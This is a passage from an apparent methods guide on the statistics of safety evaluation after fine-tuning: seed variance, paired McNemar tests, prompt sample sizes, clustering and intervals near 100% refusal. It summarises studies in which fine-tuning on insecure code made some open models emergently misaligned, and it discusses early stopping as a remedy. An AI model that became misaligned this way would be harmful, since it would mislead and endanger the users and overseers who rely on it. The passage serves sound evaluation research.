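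López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used LoRA to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They ran each of three training recipes with two seeds and compared the seeds after each of 12 epochs. The table shows the largest gap they found for four of their scores.

| Score | Largest gap between the two seeds |
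|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 8.0 points |
| Refusal of harmless political prompts | 6.5 points |
| Refusal of manipulative political requests | 4.1 points |
| Unsafe responses, average of three benchmarks | 2.3 points |

Over-refusal scores moved the most between seeds. XSTest has only 250 prompts, and the models sampled their responses, so sampling noise probably widened the gap on that test. Noise can't explain the 6.5-point gap on the harmless political prompts, because there were 1,539 of them and independent sampling would give that gap a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points.

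Each figure is the largest of about 35 comparisons, so it also overstates the typical gap. After the final epoch, the two seeds' XSTest scores differed by 3.2 points for the recipe that refused about 70% of the harmless prompts, and by 0.4 points for each of the two recipes that refused 3% and 9%. Scores close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary, so seed variance measured at one refusal rate may not apply at another.

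López-Ávila and colleagues describe their comparison as a sensitivity check, not a reliable estimate of variance. With two runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the measured value, so even when two seeds score close together, a third might score far from both.

### A seed can shift many benchmarks together

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of the seed while checking their training procedure. They ran direct preference optimisation with three different seeds on an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. A fourth run reused the first seed. Each model gave 20 responses to every prompt, so random variation between responses had little effect on the averages. The table shows refusal rates on four of the seven prompt sets.

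| Prompt set | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | First seed repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 71.6% | 67.4% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 91.2% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 55.6% | 49.9% | 50.9% | 54.1% |
| OR-Bench (harmless requests that sound harmful) | 37.3% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 36.7% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores across the three seeds ranged from 2.8 points on StrongREJECT to 7.6 points on OR-Bench, so over-refusal again varied the most. On SORRY-Bench, the standard deviation across the three seeds was about 2.1 points, close to the roughly 2.2 points in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

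The model trained with the first seed refused more often than the other two on all seven prompt sets, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. The seed seems to have changed how readily the model refuses in general. A team can detect a shift like this only with more training runs, because it moves refusal rates in the same direction on every prompt set, and adding prompts or benchmarks won't average it out.

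Repeating the first seed changed the refusal rates by at most 1.6 points, so rounding differences during training mattered much less than the seed. The studies cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found the two effects to be about equal. One repeated run is weak evidence against that finding, but Chang and colleagues also retrained 12 other models with the same seeds and a different arrangement of GPUs. Those models' refusal rates changed by at most 2.2 points on any prompt set.

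In the 440-prompt example, the original checkpoint refused 95% of harmful requests, the control fine-tune 93% and the treated fine-tune 92%. The most similar refusal rates in the table are those on StrongREJECT, which have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across seeds. If the same value applied to this example, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the 0.9-point gap between the treated and control models would be well within noise.

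Random flips are unlikely to explain the three-point drop from the original checkpoint, so that particular fine-tuned model is probably less safe. But three points is only two standard deviations, and another seed could easily have produced a drop of one point or five.

### One base model or several

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested how much a model's weaknesses depend on its pretraining run. They started from 75 base models, which had only learned to predict text, with one billion parameters each. An earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained these models on 25 different collections of text, or data recipes, using three seeds per recipe. They gave every base model the same instruction tuning and preference optimisation, including safety data, with two post-training seeds. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

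Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge labelled the refusals. For any two models, the researchers could then calculate how closely their compliance rates on individual prompts were correlated. Sampling noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for identical models, so they corrected for it:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' measured rates. Each reliability is estimated from the agreement between two halves of that model's responses.

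| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between prompts that one model's rates can predict in the other's. That share is about 97% for two models from the same pretraining run with different post-training seeds, 66% for two pretraining runs on the same data, and 61% for runs on different data. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. A new pretraining run changed which prompts a model failed on much more than a new post-training seed did, and changing the data as well added little.

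The results for individual prompts follow the same pattern. When one model complied with a prompt at least nine times in ten, a second model did too in 75.0% of cases if it came from the same pretraining run, and in 60.9% if it came from another run on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed.

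Fixing the pretraining seed doesn't eliminate the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. The average correlation among the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs that used different seeds on the same data. Because of rounding, the repeated runs differed from the first training step. After nearly 70,000 steps, their weights were almost as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

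The results for the average compliance rate differed from those for the pattern across prompts. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in that average among the three stages at which the models differed.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

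The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three sources is uncertain. Still, the post-training seed matters more here than the correlation of 0.984 suggests, because a constant difference between two models does not affect their correlation. If one model complied five points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1.

A single model's average was typically 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe. The recipes differed by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. In 23.4% of cases, Chang and colleagues got the opposite order when they compared two recipes using one model from each instead of the six-model averages.

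If the variance shares in the table also apply to this error of 3.44 points, the pretraining run contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1. A team with only one base model could repeat post-training with dozens of seeds and still have an error of about 2.7 points. With three base models and one post-training seed for each, the error would be 1.99 points.

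Twenty fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could show quite precisely what a dataset does to that checkpoint, which is enough for a company that plans to use only that checkpoint. But a claim about language models in general would still rest on a single case, because the unit of replication for that claim is the base model. The average drop in safety may not carry over to other base models, and the particular prompts on which safety fell are even less likely to.

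The models differed in their pretraining and safety training, but none was later fine-tuned on other data, so the experiment did not test a safety regression. The change in score from before to after fine-tuning could vary less between base models than the scores themselves do, because any difference present both before and after cancels out. The result may also be weaker for ordinary refusal benchmarks. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, pretraining runs on one of the data recipes had a correlation of 0.890.

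Another weakness was that the judge counted many refusals as compliance. It put the average compliance rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels reduced this to 27.8%. The main pattern didn't depend on those mistakes, because models from the same pretraining run again resembled each other more closely when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand.

Few teams have enough compute to repeat pretraining. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1B model once, compared with about 30 for the later training. Testing several publicly available model families takes much less compute, but they differ in architecture and data as well as in their pretraining runs.

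### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how consistently emergent misalignment results from training on insecure code. They used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, separately on secure code. They repeated both runs with a second seed, though one model has no second-seed result.

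The fine-tuned models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions for alignment from 0 to 10. In the table, a positive gap means the model trained on insecure code scored worse than its control. The p-values are in brackets.

| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed |
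|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | +3.06 (< 0.001) | +4.42 (< 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (< 0.001) | +1.21 (< 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (< 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (< 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (0.287) | +0.18 (0.387) |
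| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (0.289) | +0.24 (0.376) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (0.274) | +0.28 (0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (0.732) | +0.35 (0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (0.151) | −0.48 (0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (0.853) | no result |

Schreiber and Goldstein called emergent misalignment consistent if a model scored significantly worse than its control with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard. Three other models scored significantly worse with one seed, and six with neither. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is "far from universal" and occurs consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

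They also reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, whose alignment score was 77.0% after training on insecure code and 90.4% after training on secure code. Its refusal rates on StrongREJECT were almost the same, at 98.1% and 99.0%, so a team that measured only refusals would have missed most of the difference.

The conclusion about open models depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became significantly misaligned. However, many of the test sentences were about safety and harm, which made them closer to the training data.

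The conclusion is also broader than the p-values support. Each p-value is based on 720 completions from one treated model and 720 from one control, so it can show whether those two models differ, but not whether insecure code would make models worse on average across seeds.

### Requiring significance with both seeds

A rule that requires two significant results misses many real effects. Suppose insecure code does harm a model, each seed has the same power to detect the harm, and the two tests are independent. The chances are then as follows.

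| Power with each seed | Significant with both | Significant with one | Significant with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

If two tests each have 50% power, a real effect is significant in both only a quarter of the time and looks inconsistent, with just one significant result, half of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this explanation quite well. If six of the models had a real effect and each test had 60% power, we would expect about two consistent models, three inconsistent ones and one with no significant result.

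The disagreement between seeds is also less clear than the labels suggest. For Llama-3.1-70B, it depends on one p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. All three inconsistent models had a positive gap with both seeds. If we estimate each gap's standard error from its size and p-value, the two gaps don't differ significantly for any of the three models. Where the report gives only "< 0.001", this estimate assumes that the standard errors are similar for both seeds.

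Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct provides better evidence of a real seed effect. Its gap went from +0.33 with the first seed to −0.37 with the second, a change of about 2.8 standard errors. With the second seed, the model trained on insecure code was significantly better aligned than its control, which Schreiber and Goldstein counted as no emergent misalignment. A team that ran only that seed might have concluded that training on insecure code improves alignment.

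The negative results also differ in how informative they are. In five of the six models with no sign of emergent misalignment, the estimated standard errors are between 0.17 and 0.34. A test that precise would detect a gap of one point, about the size found in Qwen3-235B, at least 80% of the time. These results therefore support the claim that insecure code affected the smaller models less. For the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, the negative result is weak evidence because the standard error is about one point, and the test would detect the same gap only about 17% of the time.

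The rule rarely produces false positives. If insecure code had no effect, each test would show significant harm 2.5% of the time, and both would do so 0.06% of the time. The true chance of both is higher because the p-values leave out variation between training runs, but the two consistent results are still convincing.

The rule is therefore suitable for finding clearly affected models, but not for counting how many models are affected. A better way to estimate the size of the effect would be to average the gaps across seeds and report an interval that includes the variation between runs. Two seeds are too few to give a useful interval.

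### Early checkpoints that appear safe

Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that stopping training early can prevent emergent misalignment. They examined the seven runs that ended significantly worse than their controls, testing about eight checkpoints from each. They worked backwards from the last checkpoint, chose the first one with a p-value of at least 0.05, and called it safe. On average, the chosen checkpoints had learned 93% of the coding task.

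By this definition, a checkpoint also counts as safe if the test misses a real gap. With 50% power, half of the checkpoints with a real gap would pass. Searching through several checkpoints makes a false pass more likely. If three checkpoints had real gaps and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 87.5% of the time. The true figure would be lower because checkpoints from the same run have related results, but the search still favours checkpoints that happened to score well.

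With the first seed, the final Llama-3.1-70B model had a gap of +0.99 and a p-value of 0.051, so it would count as safe. Qwen3-235B had a gap of +1.02 with the same seed and counts as misaligned. The gaps are almost identical, and the verdicts differ mainly because the test measured them with different precision.

The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first seed, its gap stayed close to zero until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93.3% of the task, and then grew sharply. This pattern is much better evidence than a large estimate that narrowly misses significance.

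The best stopping point can also depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant gap came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the second. A team that chose step 24 after a single run could get a misaligned model if it retrained with a new seed. But by step 12, the run with the second seed had learned only 75.1% of the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein's adversarial prompts revealed problems that the standard test had missed. On these prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, with a decline similar to that of its secure-code control.

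A team should call a checkpoint safe only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of one point, the final Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model from the first seed would pass, because its interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, but Llama-3.1-70B, whose interval runs from about 0 to 2, would not. A pass would apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a claim about the stopping rule would need the same result from several training seeds.

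## How many prompts are needed to detect a small drop

A team choosing between two particular models can treat both as fixed. It wants to know whether the fine-tuned model refuses less often than the original checkpoint on the population of prompts that the benchmark represents. The remaining chance error comes from the selection of prompts and the randomness of responses. Testing more prompts reduces both, but it does not reduce the variation between training runs.

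### Different prompts for each model

Suppose the team in the 440-prompt example had tested each model on its own set of 440 prompts. The two refusal rates would be independent, so their variances would add. With true rates p₁ and p₂ and n prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With 418 and 405 refusals, the standard error of the difference is 1.66 points. The drop of 2.95 points is 1.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

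To be significant, a measured drop must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of prompts needed per model to detect a drop of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The squared term is about 7.85. For a drop from 95% to 92%, the formula gives 1,057 prompts per model.

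### The same prompts for both models

In the actual example, both models answered the same prompts. Give each prompt a score of +1 if only the original checkpoint refuses it, −1 if only the fine-tuned model does, and 0 if they behave alike. Let b be the share of prompts scoring +1 and c the share scoring −1. The average score is the drop, b − c, and the variance per prompt is

b + c − (b − c)²

Here b is 22/440 and c is 9/440, so the variance is 0.070, compared with 0.121 for separate sets of prompts. The standard error falls to 1.26 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.5 to 5.4 points.

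The exact McNemar test, which tests whether flips in either direction are equally likely, gives the split of 22 to 9 a p-value of about 0.03. The difference between the two refusal rates is therefore significant with pairing but not without it. It would lose significance if two of the 22 new compliant responses were mislabelled refusals, because the split would then be 20 to 9 and the p-value 0.06.

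The paired sample size is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The number of prompts needed depends on both c and the size of the drop. The table gives the number needed for 80% power when the initial refusal rate is 95%.

| True drop | Different prompts, per model | Same prompts, c = 2% | Same prompts, c = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,155 | 3,917 | 7,057 |
| 3 points | 1,057 | 603 | 952 |
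| 5 points | 432 | 275 | 401 |

Pairing helps most when few prompts flip from compliance to refusal. If the two models' responses to a prompt were unrelated, c would be 4.6% for a three-point drop, and pairing would not help. With c at 2%, the experiment with 440 prompts has 67% power to detect a three-point drop, compared with 44% for separate sets of prompts. Its minimum detectable effect is 3.7 points instead of 4.9.

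These figures use a normal approximation, and the exact test is slightly less likely to detect a real drop. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated tests designed to have 80% power and found that the exact test had a median power of 76%. Reaching 80% would take about 10% more prompts. The exact test also needs at least six flips to reach significance, because even five in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625.

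Kotawala also compared five language models on four capability benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The sample-size formula uses the variance of the difference between two models' scores. It is easy to mistakenly use the variance of one model's scores, adjusted for the correlation between models, which in Kotawala's example gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

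The share of flips can matter more than the size of the measured change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods for answering questions about videos. At the same sample size, a 3.0-point gain with few flips was more informative than a 3.5-point gain with many.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 capability questions and found that scores can change on many questions without falling overall. One version scored differently from the original model on 9.0% of the questions and lost 0.79 points overall, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Another scored differently on 8.7% but lost nothing overall. The paired standard error of the first version's drop was 0.19 points. Treating the original and compressed models' scores as independent would have given about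 0.44, making the drop look much less certain.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which can detect only a decline. This halves the p-value in the 440-prompt example to 0.015 and reduces the prompts needed for a three-point drop from 603 to 475. A one-sided test is reasonable if the team chooses it before seeing the results and has no interest in improvements. But fine-tuning sometimes makes a model refuse more, as it did with GPT-4o-mini, and a one-sided test would miss that.

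The confidence interval should use the same pairing as the test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to compare a model's decisions on pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's gender. They reported 52 effects, but a third of the 95% intervals included zero. They had calculated the intervals with a method for independent samples, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the test results.

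### Several responses to each prompt

A team with a fixed set of prompts can still gain precision by collecting more responses to each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a paired sample-size formula that separates the two sources of variance:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's responses to the same prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from prompt to prompt. Collecting more responses shrinks only the σ terms. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but ω² already takes account of the correlation between the models.)

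Miller's example has 198 questions, with σ² = 1/6 for each model and ω² = 1/9. Miller reports that collecting ten responses per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Recalculating gives 13.3% and 7.6%. The error in ω² is larger. Miller assumes that expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. With the corrected value, collecting ten responses instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 12.9% to 6.8%. In another of Miller's examples, the same correction reduces the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference from 969 to 727.

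The correction slightly strengthens the case for repeated responses, but the assumption that scores are evenly spread fits refusals poorly. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts almost every time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench and assumed at the outset that the model would tend to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or nearly never. If so, responses to the same prompt vary less than in Miller's example, and averaging them removes less noise.

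A team can estimate σ² by running the same model twice on the same prompts and halving the share of prompts that it refuses in only one of the two runs. This works because, if a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two responses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one response. Suppose that share is 2% for the original checkpoint and 4% for the fine-tuned model. In the case with b = 5% and c = 2%, the total variance is 0.069. The responses contribute 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.030 of this, and the remaining 0.039 is ω².

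With ten responses per prompt from each model, detecting a three-point drop would take 368 prompts instead of 603. If the team had 440 prompts, its power would rise from 67% to 87%. But each model would have to produce about 3,700 responses instead of 603. When new prompts are available, they are a better use of computing time, since each one reduces both kinds of variance.

Wang measured both kinds of variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that response variance was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with unpaired single responses. Either pairing or averaging over several responses reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. A true difference exactly at one of these thresholds would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the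 true difference would have to be 16 points instead of 11, or 3 to 6 points instead of 2 to 4.

Wang also proposes a rule of thumb for single responses, in which the variance of the paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. At a refusal rate of 95%, the variance is 0.0475, and detecting a three-point drop would take about 415 prompts. Using the flips in the 440-prompt example instead gives about 600. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so a team measuring refusals should use its own flip rates.

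Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging several responses to each question. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the response variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single response is 1/4 in both cases, and at temperature 0 averaging repeated responses cannot reduce it. The team would also be measuring the model under different conditions from those its users will meet.

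If a team samples ten responses to each of 440 prompts, it should average them for each prompt before calculating a standard error, because the 4,400 responses are not independent. An estimate of ω² needs a further correction, because the variance of an average of five responses still includes a fifth of the response variance. Wang found that omitting this correction gave errors of about 70% in one test, even with 2,000 questions.

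### Several wordings of one request

So far, the calculations have assumed that prompts are independent. A benchmark might instead contain 88 harmful requests, each in five wordings. If fine-tuning makes a model comply with one wording, it will often comply with the others too, so 440 such prompts contain less information than 440 unrelated ones. The design effect measures the loss:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

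Here m is the number of wordings per request, and ρ is the correlation between their difference scores (the +1, −1 and 0 defined earlier). If ρ is 0.5, D is 3, so the 440 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. To detect a three-point drop, the team would need about 1,810 prompts instead of 603, made from 362 separate requests.

Extra wordings of a request add some information, but usually less than new requests would. If all five wordings always gave the same result, the test would be only as informative as one with 88 prompts. In practice, the results sometimes differ. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies harmless requests for which small changes in wording, with no change in meaning, switch a model from answering to refusing.

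Miller measured the effect of clustering on capability benchmarks. MGSM has 2,500 maths questions, but these are 250 problems translated into ten languages. Accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same adjustment tripled the standard error for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, making it only about as precise as 1,000 independent questions.

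For a paired comparison, Miller's clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √{Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̄)]²}

where d_ic is the difference score for wording i of request c, and d̄ is the average over all n prompts. In words, the team adds up the deviations within each request, squares each total, adds the squares and takes the square root. Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other before squaring, which is why related prompts increase the result. The ordinary McNemar test makes no such allowance, so its p-values will usually be too small for a benchmark with several wordings per request.

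Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, into its 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, ρ was only 0.036, but accounting for this grouping raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects.

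The team can treat the 44 topics in SORRY-Bench, with ten prompts each, as fixed if its claim concerns only those topics. If the claim concerns harmful requests in general, the topics are a sample and should count as clusters. With ρ at 0.1, the benchmark's 440 prompts would then give about as much precision as 232 independent prompts.

### Refusal rates near 100%

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate works badly near 0% and 100%. If a model refuses 98 of 100 prompts, the interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. If it refuses all 100, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

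The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate value of the true rate rather than at the measured one. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate p:

{p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 98 refusals out of 100 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. An exact interval, which uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. It is slightly wider here because it guarantees at least 95% coverage.

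Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. For the difference between two paired rates, the Bonett–Price interval performed best. It adds one imaginary flip in each direction before calculating the standard error, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when there are few real flips. In the 440-prompt example, it runs from 0.4 to 5.5 points, almost the same as the simpler interval. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the test items, because they were too narrow for paired yes-or-no results even at 100 items.

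When a model refuses every prompt, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on its compliance rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no compliant responses to n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n. Refusing all 440 prompts in a test is therefore consistent with a compliance rate of about 0.7%, or nearly 7,000 compliant responses to a million similar requests. This limit is one-sided, and the upper ends of the two-sided exact and Wilson intervals are slightly higher, at 0.8% and 0.9%.

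A perfect score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how rare failures are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model with a 1% compliance rate has about a 0.5% chance of a perfect score, while a model with a 0.5% compliance rate has a 7% chance, so a perfect score favours the safer model by about 14 to 1. But for compliance rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a perfect score barely distinguishes the two models.

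Under the unpaired formula, detecting a rise in compliance from 0.5% to 1% requires about 4,670 prompts per model, which is more than most refusal benchmarks contain.

One option is to concentrate on prompts whose results might flip, since prompts on which both models always agree do not affect McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression.

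The approach is riskier for safety because fine-tuning could make a model comply with prompts that the original checkpoint always refused, and a test without those prompts would miss the damage. The trimmed benchmark also no longer measures the overall refusal rate. A team could use it for quick checks during development and keep the full benchmark for the final comparison.

### What small tests miss and exaggerate

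Suppose that, among 440 prompts, 14 switch from refusal to compliance and 8 switch from compliance to refusal. The p-value is 0.29, but the 95% interval for the drop in refusal rate runs from −0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, so a drop of three points remains possible.

To support a claim of no important change, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues require the whole 90% interval to lie within three percentage points of zero. Here the interval runs from −0.4 to 3.1 points, so it narrowly fails this test. If the two models had the same true refusal rate and 2% of prompts flipped in each direction, a team would need 381 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If the limit were one point instead of three, it would need 3,426.

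Small tests also exaggerate the drops they detect. With 100 separate prompts per model and a true drop from 95% to 92%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a measured drop must be at least about 7 points to be significant, more than twice the true drop. The exact threshold varies slightly with the scores, so a fall from 97 refusals to 90 would be significant, but a fall from 95 to 88 would not. The table shows how the exaggeration shrinks as the test grows.

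| Prompts per model | Power | Smallest significant drop | Average significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 6.8 points | 8.6 points |
| 440 | 44% | 3.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,057 | 80% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

If researchers publish only significant results, the published drops from 100-prompt tests will be almost three times too large on average, even if the researchers measure honestly. The estimates from all such tests would average out to the true drop of three points, but the published average leaves out the tests that found smaller drops.

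A small test can also suggest a drop where there is none. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a refusal test that was so small it would have led them to conclude that training a model on its own answers had reduced refusals by 10 points. On a test with only ten prompts, a drop of that size occurs when just one response changes from a refusal to an answer.

A team that uses an exaggerated estimate to plan its next experiment will also test too few prompts. Suppose it reads about a drop of 8.6 points and wants 80% power to detect a drop of that size. The unpaired formula gives 176 prompts per model. If the true drop is three points, that experiment has only about a 21% chance of detecting it, and a failure to replicate may be mistaken for evidence that the drop was never real. The team should instead plan for the smallest drop that would change its decision to release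 the model.

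## How many training runs are needed

A company that plans to release one particular fine-tuned model doesn't need to train it again to test its safety, because users will never use the models that other seeds would have produced. But a claim that a dataset or method weakens refusals covers every model that training with that dataset or method could produce, so one training run is a sample of one, however many prompts the team tests.

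### What counts as one observation

The unit of replication is whatever a team must repeat independently to support its claim. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines this unit as a training run from one initial seed. Checkpoints saved during a run count as repeated measurements of that run, not as new observations.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. It advises summarising each run with one number, such as its refusal rate, and calculating the standard error from those numbers. If a team trains five models on a dataset and gives each one 440 prompts, it has 2,200 responses but only five independent observations of the dataset's effect.

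Some claims need several training datasets as well as several seeds. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, studied how a model can pick up a preference from another model's outputs even when they never mention that preference. For each preference, they generated one set of 10,000 training examples and fine-tuned on it with five seeds. Their confidence intervals cover variation in the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, but not variation between generated datasets. A claim about such datasets in general would need several of them.

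Random controls also need more than one draw. Nadaf removed a small set of directions from a model's internal activations during fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. But Nadaf drew only one random set, so the uncertainty interval for that control reflects variation across prompts but not across random sets.

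### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Suppose a team compares two fine-tuning conditions, such as a treated fine-tune and its control. It trains S models in each condition, gives all of them the same N prompts and collects K responses to each prompt. Four kinds of variation affect the difference between the two average refusal rates:

- Seed variance (V_seed): some runs refuse more often than others across all prompts.
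- Condition-by-prompt variance (V_cp): the treatment has a larger effect on some prompts than on others.
- Seed-by-prompt variance (V_sp): each run has its own weak spots.
- Response variance (V_r): one model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Averaging over runs reduces the seed variance to V_seed/S. Each condition has S × N combinations of run and prompt and S × N × K responses, so the team divides V_sp and V_r by those numbers. All three arise separately in the two conditions and therefore count twice. The general difficulty of each prompt cancels out because both conditions use the same prompts. Only the variation in the treatment's effect remains, and it counts once:

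variance of the difference = 2V_seed/S + V_cp/N + 2V_sp/(SN) + 2V_r/(SNK)

Adding prompts cannot shrink the first term, because it does not contain N. The table shows the standard error of the difference for a seed standard deviation of 2 points (V_seed = 0.0004). It uses invented values for the other variances, 0.009 for V_cp and 0.015 each for V_sp and V_r.

| Runs per condition | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error |
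|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 440 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 4,400 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 440 | 1 | 1.1 points |

Ten runs with 440 prompts produce as many responses as one run with 4,400, but the standard error is less than half as large.

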